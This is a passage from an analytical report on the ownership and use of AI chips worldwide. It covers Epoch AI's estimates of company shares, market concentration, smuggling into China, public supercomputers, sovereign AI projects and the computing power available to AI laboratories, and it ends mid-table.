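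Epoch AI estimates its uncertainty with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation thousands of times and draws each uncertain input at random from a plausible range. Epoch AI publishes the median result, with the 5th and 95th percentiles as a 90 per cent range. For Google's own chips, the TPUs, the range is 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100e. If the other estimates stayed the same, Google's share of the world total would be 22 per cent at the low end and 27 per cent at the high end, and the five companies' combined share would range only from 70 to 72 per cent.

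Two companies' ranges can also overlap even when there is little doubt about which owns more chips. If Nvidia sold fewer chips than expected, Microsoft and Meta would both have fewer, but Microsoft would still have more than Meta.

The ranges account for errors in the inputs but not in the method. In March 2026, a change of method moved the estimate for Amazon by more than most of the ranges would suggest. Epoch AI had inferred the number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from Project Rainier, a group of Amazon data centres. When it switched to volumes that Amazon had disclosed, its estimate fell from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million. Each chip is equivalent to about two-thirds of an H100, so the revision removed about 0.7 million H100e. Under the old count, Amazon would have had about 3.2 million H100e, close to Microsoft's 3.4 million.

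The dataset also omits the AI chips that Microsoft and Meta design themselves. Epoch AI left them out because both companies make far fewer than Google or Amazon, although Meta alone has installed hundreds of thousands. Both companies probably own a little more computing power than the table shows.

### How concentrated the ownership is

The five largest owners have a combined share (CR5) of 71 per cent. The HHI, the sum of squared shares, is harder to calculate because two rows of the table each combine many owners.

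The squared shares of the five companies and xAI add up to 625 + 289 + 169 + 121 + 25 + 9 = 1,238. The Chinese companies hold another 5 per cent, and everyone else, including CoreWeave, holds the remaining 21 per cent. If thousands of tiny owners shared that 26 per cent, the HHI would be about 1,238. If one Chinese company held all 5 per cent and a single other owner held all 21 per cent, they would add 25 and 441, and the HHI would be about 1,704.

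The upper figure is impossible in practice. Epoch AI ranks CoreWeave, with 4 per cent, as the sixth-largest owner, so nobody in "Other" has more than that. The only likely exception would be a Chinese company with more than four-fifths of all the AI chips in Chinese hands. Within the 4 per cent limit, "Other" would be most concentrated if it consisted of six owners with 4 per cent each and one with 2 per cent, which would add 100 to the HHI and bring it to 1,338.

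AI chip ownership has an HHI between 1,238 and 1,338, which is what seven or eight owners of equal size would produce. The 2023 US merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. AI chip ownership falls below that level because no company has much more than a quarter of the total, and five large rivals score far lower than one dominant firm. The comparison is loose because the guidelines concern companies that sell to the same customers, while Meta and much of Google use their chips themselves. A business that wants to rent computing power therefore has fewer large owners to choose from than the HHI implies.

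### Neoclouds and the rest of "Other"

CoreWeave's holdings are the best documented in the dataset because the company is publicly traded and does little except rent out AI chips. It reported 53,000 chips and 70 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, and 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts a year later. That increase works out to 1,472 watts per added chip, including the rest of the server. In 2025 CoreWeave published only its power capacity, which reached 850 megawatts. Epoch AI divided the added megawatts by the power needs of the chips Nvidia was selling at the time, and estimated that CoreWeave had the equivalent of 781,000 H100 chips in operation, or 852,000 including chips awaiting installation.

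Two checks support the estimate. At typical rental prices, CoreWeave's chips should have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, and the company reported $5.1 billion. If CoreWeave had the same ratio of computing power to electric power as a large Oracle site in Abilene, Texas, it would have 734,000 H100e, which is also close to the estimate.

Much less is known about the 3.35 million H100e in the last row of the table. Epoch AI thinks most of the Nvidia chips in that row may belong to neoclouds. There are dozens of these companies, including Nebius, Nscale, Lambda and Crusoe. Other owners include research laboratories, national projects that governments support but companies mostly own, and companies that run their own AI systems. Tesla, for example, reported 120,000 H100e for training in September 2025.

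CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined, which suggests that the well-known neoclouds cannot account for all of the last row. If the estimate holds for AI chips, those 15 companies have less than 0.85 million H100e between them, and at least 2.5 million belong to someone else. CoreWeave may cite this estimate because it is favorable to the company, but even if the 15 had twice as many chips, the kind of owner would still be unknown for about half of the row. The row may include many cloud companies in Asia and the Middle East that publish little.

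Some of Nvidia's best chips have probably gone to China illegally. American export rules bar their sale to Chinese customers, and Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in the equivalent of between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100 chips in 2024 and 2025. Chinese companies have officially bought the equivalent of only about 400,000 H100s from Nvidia since 2022, so smugglers may have supplied more Nvidia computing power than Nvidia did. Trade records also suggest smuggling. Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia over the two years, but according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China.

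Counting smuggled chips would raise Chinese companies' share from about 5 per cent to between 7 and 13 per cent. At the upper end, they would own about as much as Amazon. The five American companies' share would stay at 71 per cent, because Epoch AI assumes that the smuggled chips passed through server makers and small cloud firms, so it subtracts them from "Other".

### Ownership on paper and chips in use

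Epoch AI assigns chips to owners by an informal rule, which matters most where several companies have a stake in the same site. xAI and outside investors jointly own xAI's second large data centre in Memphis, but Epoch AI counts all the chips there as xAI's. At Abilene, Oracle buys the chips while two other firms own the site. A stricter definition would shift some chips from technology companies to investors, but too little of the contracts is public to calculate how many.

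In other cases the rule understates how much computing power a hyperscaler controls. Microsoft, for example, rents chips from neoclouds and rents them out to its own customers. Epoch AI counts these chips as the neocloud's, although Microsoft decides who uses them.

Installation delays could also distort the shares. The figures include chips that have been sold but not yet installed, and some owners may have a larger fraction of their chips waiting than others. At CoreWeave the fraction was 8 per cent, and it would be higher at a hyperscaler that bought chips further ahead of completing its buildings.

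In the extreme case, all the AI computing power that had been sold but was not yet running would have belonged to the five largest companies. If that were a fifth of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, the five would have owned 10.2 million of the 16 million H100e in operation, or 64 per cent. If it were two-fifths, they would still have owned 6.2 million of 12 million, or 52 per cent.

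xAI's share is too low for a related reason. Epoch AI based it mostly on data centres already running, while for the hyperscalers it used sales. If a fifth of xAI's chips were also awaiting installation, it would have owned nearly 0.7 million H100e.

### Measuring by inference instead

These shares are measured in peak 8-bit operations, and a different unit would change the order of the companies. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* uses Epoch AI's index of agentic inference capacity. The Russian technology site iXBT described the calculation in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). The index estimates how many requests a chip can handle at once when a model already has 262,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in memory and must process about 1,000 new ones for each request. On this index, one Nvidia GB300 chip, a late version of Blackwell, equals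 eight H200s.

In mid-2026 Nvidia's Blackwell chips accounted for half of the world's peak operations but about 73 per cent of its inference capacity. All other chips had the remaining 27 per cent or so, which means Blackwell chips provided about 2.7 times as much inference capacity per peak operation as the rest did on average.

Companies with many Blackwell chips gain from this measure at the expense of those with older chips. According to Epoch AI, Blackwell accounted for roughly 40 per cent of peak operations, or about 8 million H100e, at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that American hyperscalers bought Nvidia's chips in the same mix as other customers outside China, so the Blackwells can be divided according to the hyperscalers' 2025 revenue shares. Giving each Blackwell H100e a weight of 2.7 and every other H100e a weight of 1 produces these rough results.

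| Company | Share of peak operations | Rough share of inference capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 25% | 19% |
| Microsoft | 17% | 19% |
| Amazon | 13% | 11% |
| Meta | 11% | 12% |
| Oracle | 5% | 6% |
| All five | 71% | 67% |

The figure for Google is too low. The calculation gives its TPUs the same weight as old Hopper chips, but its newest model, the TPUv7, provided about 14 per cent of the world's inference capacity by mid-2026, half of all the capacity not provided by Blackwell chips. Google could rank above or below Microsoft. The combined share of the five companies changes much less, because the calculation shifts some of Google's and Amazon's share to Microsoft, Meta and Oracle.

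The index also assumes perfect software. In a test with Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, GB300 chips reached about half the speed the index predicted, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*. If all Blackwell chips ran at half their predicted speed and all other chips matched theirs, Blackwell's share of inference capacity would drop from 73 to about 57 per cent, much closer to its share of peak operations.

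### Signs of change in 2026

Two developments in 2026 work against the five companies. For the quarter that ended in January, Nvidia reported that its five largest customers accounted for slightly over 50 per cent of data-centre revenue and that growth came mainly from other customers. Epoch AI lowered its figure for the five companies' share of Nvidia's sales that quarter to 53 per cent. Neoclouds have also kept growing. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, listed Oracle and six neoclouds as the fastest-growing second-tier cloud providers for the third quarter of 2026, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026).

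Google has also begun to sell its chips. Until the end of 2025, Epoch AI could assign every TPU to Google, which rented them out without selling them. Anthropic has ordered $21 billion worth, with deliveries of about 1 gigawatt expected in 2026. Epoch AI converts that into roughly 600,000 TPUv7 chips, which would equal almost 1.4 million H100e, more than Oracle owned at the end of 2025. Anthropic, which has rented nearly all its computing power, would then be among the larger owners of AI chips. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) also names Oracle, OpenAI and Meta as TPU customers, and Google's parent company called sales of TPU systems "a meaningful contributor to revenue growth" in its third-quarter results. Anyone counting chip ownership for 2026 will have to work out which of these customers bought the hardware and which only rented it.

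These changes would have to be very large to end the five companies' majority. If buyers add about 33 million H100e during 2026, the world total will be about 53 million. The five would own less than half of that only if they bought less than 37 per cent of the year's chips. If they bought 60 per cent, they would own 64 per cent of the total.

### The wider measure of all data centres

Synergy Research Group, now part of TechInsights, measures the capacity of data centres whatever kind of server they hold, so its figures cover more than AI chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 57 per cent of all hyperscale data-centre capacity in early 2026, according to TechInsights' *US Hyperscalers Now Drive 15 of the World's Top 20 Datacenter Markets*. Their share has fallen slowly, from 60 per cent in Synergy's *Hyperscale Data Centers Hit the Thousand Mark* and 58 per cent in its *Hyperscale Spending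 Spree is Driving Dramatic Growth in Data Center Capacity*.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 57 per cent of hyperscale data-centre capacity at the end of 2025, but only about 27 per cent of all data-centre capacity. Synergy's hyperscale category covers 21 large cloud and internet companies, which ran 48 per cent of the world's capacity, according to Computer Weekly's *Hyperscaler datacentres set to dominate by 2031*. Other organisations' own data centres had 32 per cent, and shared buildings that rent space to many customers had 20 per cent. Amazon, Microsoft and Google owned about 55 per cent of AI computing power at that time, roughly twice their share of all data-centre capacity.

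About 60 per cent of hyperscale capacity is in data centres that the operators built themselves, and they lease the rest. A company may own every server in a building it leases, so its share of AI chips can be much larger than its share of the real estate.

Synergy expects hyperscale companies to hold 67 per cent of all data centre capacity by 2031. Other organisations' own data centres held 56 per cent in 2018, and Synergy expects their share to fall to 19 per cent, though new AI hardware is slowing the decline. By this measure, ordinary companies and public bodies still hold a large part of the world's servers. Counts of AI chips leave these servers out.

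Below the top three, the ranking also differs from the ranking by AI chips. Meta comes fourth, followed by Alibaba, Tencent, Oracle, Apple, ByteDance and CoreWeave. Alibaba and Tencent each have more data-centre capacity than Oracle, although all Chinese companies together have only about as much in AI chips as Oracle does, not counting smuggled ones. China's internet companies built large data centres long before the AI boom, and American export rules have since limited which chips they can put in them.

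## What governments and universities own

Governments owned the world's most powerful AI supercomputers until a few years ago. Summit, a US Department of Energy machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, led in 2019 with 27,648 Nvidia chips. Its successor Frontier, at the same laboratory, still led in mid-2023. A year later Meta had the leading machine, and by March 2025 the leader was xAI's Colossus in Memphis, which had 200,000 chips and more than 50 times Summit's speed.

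*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) measured how far ownership had moved from governments to companies. It counted a system as an AI supercomputer if it was on one campus, used chips suited to training AI models, and had at least 1 per cent of the speed of the world's leading system when it started up. The researchers ran Google searches for each 12-day period from 2019 to early 2025, used a language model to extract names and chip counts from about 20,000 websites, and checked the candidates by hand. They also used company announcements, records of well-known AI models and the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers. After they removed duplicates, doubtful reports and planned sites, 470 systems remained.

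"Trends in AI Supercomputers" classes a system as private if a company owns it and public if a government or university does. A third class covers systems with shared ownership and private projects that got more than a quarter of their money from a government. Companies' share of total performance rose from under 40 per cent in 2019 to about 80 per cent in 2025, while the public share fell from about 60 per cent to about 15 per cent. The leading company systems became 2.7 times as powerful each year, compared with 1.9 times for the leading public ones.

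Public holdings still grew quickly. Epoch AI, which maintains the dataset, found that the total capacity of public systems grew 1.8-fold a year. Over six years, that rate would multiply capacity by 34, compared with about 390 at the companies' rate of 2.7-fold a year. Colossus's hardware cost an estimated $7 billion, while the most expensive government machines, Frontier and El Capitan, cost about $600 million each. Governments also build only a few systems for research, whereas a large technology company may build dozens to serve its users.

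### What the dataset misses

Pilz and colleagues estimate that the dataset contains only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Governments publish much more about their machines than companies do, so the true private share was probably higher than 80 per cent. The dataset has about 43 per cent of the H100s that Meta said it had at the end of 2024, 5 per cent of Google's and none of Apple's or Amazon's. It has less than 4 per cent of Google's TPUs, because Google kept them for its own data centres and had little reason to announce them.

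Chip sales can be used to estimate a range for the public share of the world's computing power. The American systems in the dataset came to 850,000 H100e in March 2025, about three-quarters of the total, so the whole dataset held roughly 1.1 million. Public systems made up 15 per cent of that, or about 170,000 H100e. Chip makers had sold nearly 7 million H100e by the end of 2024. If the dataset included every public system, the public share of the world's computing power was about 2.5 per cent. If it missed the same proportion of public and private computing power, the share was 15 per cent.

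The size threshold has the opposite effect, because it excludes most university clusters. By March 2025 a new system needed about 2,000 H100e to qualify. Princeton, for example, bought 300 H100s in 2024 for its research on language models. But it would take hundreds of such clusters to add one percentage point to the public share of the world's chips.

China is the hardest country to measure. Pilz and colleagues employed two Chinese-language analysts, and a comparison with estimates by the research firm IDC suggested that they had found 10 to 20 per cent of Chinese capacity, about the same share as elsewhere. But they could match only 3 per cent of ByteDance's reported Nvidia chips and none of Tencent's, partly because Chinese reports often give a system's speed without naming its chips or its numerical precision. If the big internet companies are mostly missing, the data probably overstate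 the state-backed share of Chinese capacity, and therefore the public share worldwide.

The gaps also affect comparisons over time. In the dataset, China's share of world performance rose from 20 per cent in 2019 to 40 per cent at the start of 2022, then fell to 15 per cent, and Pilz and colleagues could not tell whether the rise was real. A Federal Reserve note (2026) using the same data treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds. China's share also depends on the numerical precision used. It was 15 per cent of performance at 16 bits but only about 10 per cent in H100e, because many Chinese chips gain little speed from 8-bit numbers.

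### Public machines in late 2026

The TOP500 is the best-known list of public supercomputers, but it is a poor guide to AI computing power. Participation is voluntary, and cloud companies seldom enter their machines because running the test takes expensive hardware away from paying work. The ranking is also based on solving equations with 64-bit numbers. Microsoft's Eagle and Japan's government-funded Fugaku have similar scores on that test, yet Eagle is almost seven times as fast with 8-bit numbers because it has AI chips and Fugaku does not.

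China took first place on the TOP500 list of supercomputers in June 2026 with LineShine, at the national supercomputing centre in Shenzhen. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* reported 2.198 exaflops (billion billion operations per second) on the 64-bit test. LineShine came fourth on a mixed-precision test closer to AI work, with 7.92 exaflops, because it has only CPUs and no AI chips. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California told Reuters that LineShine "would not crack the top five" if the hyperscalers submitted their systems, according to The Express Tribune (2026). The top ten did not change in the November list, for which TOP500 counted 27 new systems, the fewest ever.

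The table converts some of the largest public machines into H100e. El Capitan's figure is 22 per cent of Colossus's, the ratio Pilz and colleagues give. Frontier's figure uses Epoch AI's rating of its AMD chips, about a fifth of an H100 each. Each Nvidia chip in the three European machines is equal to about one H100. LineShine's figure is the number of H100s that would match its mixed-precision result if they ran at their peak 16-bit speed. This probably understates LineShine's capacity, because no machine sustains its peak speed.

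| Machine | Owner or host | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | US Department of Energy, Lawrence Livermore | 44,000 |
| JUPITER | EuroHPC and the Jülich centre, Germany | 24,000 |
| Alps | Swiss National Supercomputing Centre | 11,000 |
| LineShine | National Supercomputer Center, Shenzhen | 8,000 or more |
| Frontier | US Department of Energy, Oak Ridge | 7,400 |
| Isambard-AI | University of Bristol, with UK government money | 5,400 |

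The six machines total about 100,000 H100e. This excludes Aurora, the third big American machine, because it runs on Intel processors that Epoch AI's sales data do not cover. Tech Edition's *China regains top position in global supercomputer rankings* lists Aurora fourth on the 64-bit test, at 1.012 exaflops. Even if Aurora matched El Capitan, the seven machines would have about 140,000 H100e, a sixth of what CoreWeave owned at the end of 2025 and about 0.3 per cent of the world's AI chips in late 2026.

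The US government plans larger systems, but with private partners. In October 2025 the Department of Energy announced Solstice, a machine with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. Industry would provide part of the investment. At 2.5 H100e per chip, Solstice would have 250,000 H100e, more than all the machines in the table.

The main public owner in Europe is EuroHPC, a joint body of the European Union and participating countries that buys supercomputers and places them at national centres. By October 2025 it had chosen 19 sites as AI Factories, where public centres add AI hardware and give start-ups and researchers computing time and technical help. The EU also wants a few "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, which would be much bigger than JUPITER, but the plan relies on private investors for most of the money.

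The British government pays for machines at universities, including Isambard-AI, and in January 2025 promised to expand this public capacity twentyfold by 2030. India's government mostly subsidises the rental of chips. By late 2025 its IndiaAI Mission had assembled a pool of about 38,000 chips of various types, which private data-centre companies own and approved users hire at reduced prices. The government therefore has a large role in how these chips are used but owns almost none of them.

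### China's state-linked centres

Public and private ownership are hard to separate in China. LineShine is clearly public, since it stands in a national centre and a team from a public university designed it, according to Sun Yat-sen University's *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking* (2026). But city governments sponsor AI computing centres that companies build and operate, and state-owned telephone companies run large data centres. Read literally, the rule that Pilz and colleagues used would classify China Mobile as private because it is a company, although the state controls it.

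*Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, by Heffernan, cites a Reuters report that Chinese regulators have told new data-centre projects that received any state funds to use only Chinese AI chips. Huawei's best chip has about half the power of an H100, so a state-backed centre that uses Huawei chips has at most about half as many H100e as chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

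Whether Chinese companies' chips count as state-owned matters a good deal within China but has a limited effect on governments' share of the world's AI computing power. The companies' officially acquired chips make up about 5 per cent of that total, and smuggled chips add another 3 per cent, by a central estimate. If the Chinese state owned all these chips, governments' share would rise by less than 9 percentage points.

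### Sovereign AI

Nvidia and many governments use the term "sovereign AI" for a country's ability to develop and run AI on infrastructure it can rely on, usually on its own territory. About 15 per cent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025 went to such projects. Since Nvidia supplies about two-thirds of the world's AI computing power, these projects received roughly a tenth of the 13 million H100e that buyers added that year, or about 1.3 million.

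That is about nine times the combined capacity of the seven public machines, because companies own most sovereign AI hardware. Some of these companies are closely tied to a state. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, which plans up to 500 megawatts of data centres and chose 18,000 Nvidia GB300 chips for its first phase. Counted as ordinary Blackwells, those chips would equal about 45,000 H100e, the same as El Capitan. In Abu Dhabi, the technology company G42 is building a campus that is planned to reach 5 gigawatts, and will operate it with several American companies. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the finished site would have 20 million H100e, as much as the world had at the end of 2025.

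Epoch AI's dataset classes both projects as public/private, along with a planned 1-gigawatt campus in France backed by money from the United Arab Emirates. It classes a 1-gigawatt Reliance Industries project in India as private, although that project would serve much the same national purpose. A government may contribute land, electricity, permits or a promise to be a customer without owning any chips.

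These projects can be used to estimate an upper limit on what governments own. If governments owned all the sovereign AI chips Nvidia sold in 2025, every AI chip in Chinese hands and the seven public machines, they would have held about 3.1 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, or 16 per cent. Sovereign projects from earlier years would add a little. The real share is much lower, because this estimate counts chips owned by ByteDance, Alibaba and dozens of commercial cloud companies as government property.

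### What academic researchers can get

Universities own very little AI computing power, but their researchers can use machines that belong to others. The national laboratories and EuroHPC centres award time, usually free, to projects that apply, and Isambard-AI does the same for British researchers. In the United States, the National AI Research Resource pilot, which began in January 2024, gives academics time on federal machines and on services that technology companies have donated.

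An award of computing time covers only part of a supercomputer's capacity, and researchers in many fields, including climate science, physics and drug research, compete for it. El Capitan exists mainly for nuclear weapons simulations. A company developing an AI model, by contrast, can keep tens of thousands of chips on one task for months.

Academics can also rent chips from cloud companies, but according to Pilz and colleagues, the cost can be prohibitive beyond a few thousand chips, even for a short time. At $2.50 per chip per hour, 5,000 H100s would cost $9 million a month. Researchers therefore often work with smaller models or study models that companies have already trained. Academic institutions produced about 65 per cent of large-scale machine learning models in 2012 and only 10 per cent in 2023, according to earlier research that Pilz and colleagues cite. Hardware can't be the only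 cause of that decline, since companies also attracted many of the researchers, but the timing is consistent with it being one cause.

Pilz and colleagues see a second problem for the public sector. When national laboratories owned the largest systems, governments knew how much computing power their countries had. Governments now depend on companies' announcements, so Pilz and colleagues suggest that they require companies to report the size of their computing infrastructure.

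### Owning chips and hosting them

A country can host computing power that foreigners own, and its companies can own computing power abroad. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, compared what 47 countries and territories host with what their companies own across the AI supply chain, from materials to services. Swiss companies have nine positions in the chain, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies have one position, while four activities take place in Vietnam. They conclude that neither a company's headquarters nor a site's location is enough to show that a government controls the activity.

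Researchers at the University of Oxford examined what nine large cloud providers offered their customers at the end of 2024 and found AI data centres in only 32 countries. American companies ran 87 of the computing hubs, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, so American and Chinese companies together ran about 95 per cent. The study counted hubs without weighting them by size and left out private facilities such as Meta's. It therefore shows how many countries depend on foreign providers, but is a poor guide to each country's share of chips.

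Epoch AI's database, published in October 2026, gives a better measure of location. It combines customs records with estimates of domestic production. Epoch AI estimates that 72 per cent of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter that reproduced the results, gives the American share as 60 to 63 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024, 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. China received 18 per cent of the chips, so the average chip sent there had about half the computing power of the average chip sent elsewhere.

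Weighting the annual shares by sales puts about 68 per cent of the world's AI computing power in the United States at the end of 2025. The five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI owned about 78 per cent. The difference implies that about 2 million H100e of American-owned computing power was abroad, or more if some of the chips in the United States were foreign-owned. Both percentages have wide margins of error, so the 2 million is only an order of magnitude.

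### Four figures for China

Estimates of China's share vary by a factor of almost three because they count different things.

| What the figure counts | H100e | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Official purchases and domestic chips of Chinese companies, end of 2025 | 1.05 million | 5% |
| The same, plus smuggled chips | 1.7 million | 9% |
| Chips located in China, supplied from 2022 to mid-2026 | – | about 10% |
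| Chips that Chinese users can reach, including rented ones abroad | 2.8 million | 14% |

The difference between 5 and 10 per cent is probably mostly due to smuggling. The ownership figure is based on chip makers' sales, which record a smuggled chip as sold to a buyer in another country. Customs records can reveal some of these chips, as with the mismatched Malaysian server shipments that Juniewicz described in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. The location figure also covers a later period and includes chips that foreign companies run in China.

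Rented computing power explains the highest figure. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up legal purchases, smuggled chips, domestic production and chips that Chinese customers use remotely, and reached 2.8 million H100e, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A second estimate, based on the needs of China's AI models, gave nearly the same number, though ChinaTalk claims confidence only within a factor of ten. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* attributes two-fifths of China's AI computing power to rented cloud services, which would be 1.1 million of the 2.8 million H100e, about as much as Chinese companies officially own.

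Much of this rented hardware is in Southeast Asia, so a data centre may count as Malaysian by location, Singaporean by ownership and Chinese by use. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told ChinaTalk that Singapore ranks third in the world for imports of AI chips relative to the size of its economy, Malaysia fourth, Thailand fifth and Indonesia eighth. An American rule of November 2026 requires licences for chips going to these countries and limits how much computing power Chinese firms can rent.

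### How the smuggling estimate works

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It estimates the number in two ways, by looking at the diversion of chips from legitimate buyers and at their sale in China.

Epoch AI's estimate of chips diverted to China starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege that about 282,000 H100e were diverted or went missing. Two cases make up nearly 90 per cent of this. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, and reporters found tens of thousands of chips unaccounted for at Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Epoch AI lowers the alleged total to allow for errors and for chips that may not have reached China, then raises it to account for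 undetected smuggling. It assumes that investigators catch about a quarter of smuggling, a rate based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. The median estimate is 530,000 H100e.

Epoch AI estimates resale by multiplying the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells, then adding some smuggling that bypasses dealers. Reporters found 70 to 100 dealers in 2024. Epoch AI allows for 38 to 150 that year, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. Its median estimate is 700,000 H100 equivalents.

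The overlap between the two results is reassuring, but they are not fully independent because they share some cases. An earlier ChinaTalk estimate of 452,000 H100e is also weak confirmation, because it started from a 2024 estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, whose method Epoch AI also adapted for the resale side. All three estimates depend heavily on how much smuggling goes undetected. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit group that investigates illicit networks, examined six months of government records and concluded that its own count of diverted chips was almost certainly too low. If investigators catch only a tenth of the trade, smuggled chips could provide more computing power than all the chips that Chinese companies bought legally or made themselves.

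## Who uses rented computing power

At the end of 2025, OpenAI had access to more computing power than Oracle, one of the five largest owners of AI chips. OpenAI rented almost all of it, mainly from Microsoft, CoreWeave and Oracle itself. Anthropic similarly rented from Amazon and Google.

Typically, a cloud company buys the chips, installs them in a data centre and remains their legal owner. The laboratory signs a contract for a fixed amount of capacity, often for about five years, and starts paying when the capacity is ready. Its engineers install their own software and decide which chips train a new model, which run experiments and which answer customers' questions. Renting spares the laboratory a huge upfront payment. OpenAI's cloud bill for 2025 was reportedly $16.3 billion. Buying computing power equivalent to 1.7 million H100 chips would have cost more than $20 billion, even at half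 the H100's price and before any spending on buildings.

Some sites serve a single customer. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, equivalent to 470,000 H100s, and Epoch AI presumes that Anthropic was the only or main user. Other chips reach their users through a middleman such as Microsoft, which was almost certainly the customer that accounted for 72 per cent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025.

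### Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing power that five American developers had for research, training and inference. The estimates cover the capacity available to each developer, including idle chips.

| Developer | H100e, December 2025 | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Electric power that OpenAI disclosed |
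| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | An assumed share of Google's chips |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Electric power, from a rival's memo |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | An assumed share of Meta's chips |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Statements about its data centres |

SpaceXAI is the new name of xAI, which is now part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Epoch AI's documentation lists it at 635,000 H100e instead of 615,000, a difference too small to affect anything below.

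The evidence is best for OpenAI, which disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, up from 0.2 gigawatts two years before. Epoch AI estimates the number of chips from this power by assuming that OpenAI's additions each year matched the mix of chips Nvidia was selling. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other equipment. A Blackwell chip needs about 2,090 watts but does 2.5 times as many operations. Using Epoch AI's adjusted capacity of 1.95 gigawatts, OpenAI would have had the equivalent of 1.3 million H100s if every chip were an H100 and 2.4 million if every chip were a Blackwell. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud bill and typical rental prices gave 1.64 million, close to the main estimate.

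Epoch AI's figure for Anthropic starts from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had a reason to make a competitor look small, so Epoch AI allows for a larger error. Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was only 42 per cent of OpenAI's, although according to the memo it had 74 per cent of OpenAI's power. Cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year could explain the gap. A much lower estimate is unlikely, because Anthropic rented large numbers of Nvidia chips and Google TPUs in addition to the computing power it had from Project Rainier.

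OpenAI and Anthropic also divide their capacity differently. In 2025, OpenAI used roughly half of its computing power for research and training and half to serve users. In the first half of 2026, serving paying customers accounted for at most 27 per cent of Anthropic's computing costs, while training, research and internal use accounted for at least 66 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

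### The split inside Google and Meta

Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, Meta's main AI division, mostly use computing power that their parent companies own, rather than renting it. The parent companies decide how much each laboratory gets. Neither publishes the amount, so these two ranges are wide.

Epoch AI starts with the 5 million H100e that Google owned and assumes that about 3.4 million were running. Google's finance chief said that about half of the company's machine-learning capacity in 2025 went to Google Cloud. Part of that half still ran DeepMind's models, because businesses use Google's Gemini models through the cloud service. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind accounted for 35 per cent of the cloud half and 57 per cent of the other half:

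0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%

Applying this to 3.4 million H100e gives 1.58 million. The 50 per cent figure comes from Google, but the other two inputs are mostly guesses, with ranges of 20 to 60 per cent and 40 to 80 per cent.

Google's accounts are weak evidence that DeepMind uses a large share of Google's computing power. Its parent company, Alphabet, spent $16.8 billion in 2025 on a budget line that consists mainly of shared AI research. That is nearly 90 per cent of what OpenAI spent on research and development. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training alone took about 40 per cent of Google's computing power, which is hard to reconcile with the finance chief's statement. If the cloud business took half, only a tenth would be left for running Gemini for consumers and for everything else Google does with AI chips.

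Meta's other big use is recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts, videos and advertisements each user sees. Meta credits them with much of a 30 per cent rise over a year in time spent on Instagram videos, and advertising brings in more than $200 billion a year. Industry analysts guessed in mid-2025 that recommenders used 50 to 60 per cent of Meta's AI chips. Epoch AI attributes to Meta's laboratory 52 per cent of the 1.7 million H100e that Meta had running, plus about 90,000 that Meta rented from cloud companies.

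### From half to under a third

The five estimates add up to 6.13 million H100e. Their share of the world's AI computing power depends on how many of the 20 million H100e sold by then were running, which would be 16 million if chips take one quarter to go into service or 12 million if they take two.

The lag also affects the estimates for Google and Meta, because Epoch AI subtracts chips awaiting installation from their fleets. The last column of the table applies the same lag to their fleets as to the world total, assuming that 60, 80 or 100 per cent of each company's chips are running.

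| H100e running worldwide | Assumed lag | Five laboratories' share | Share with the same lag at Google and Meta |
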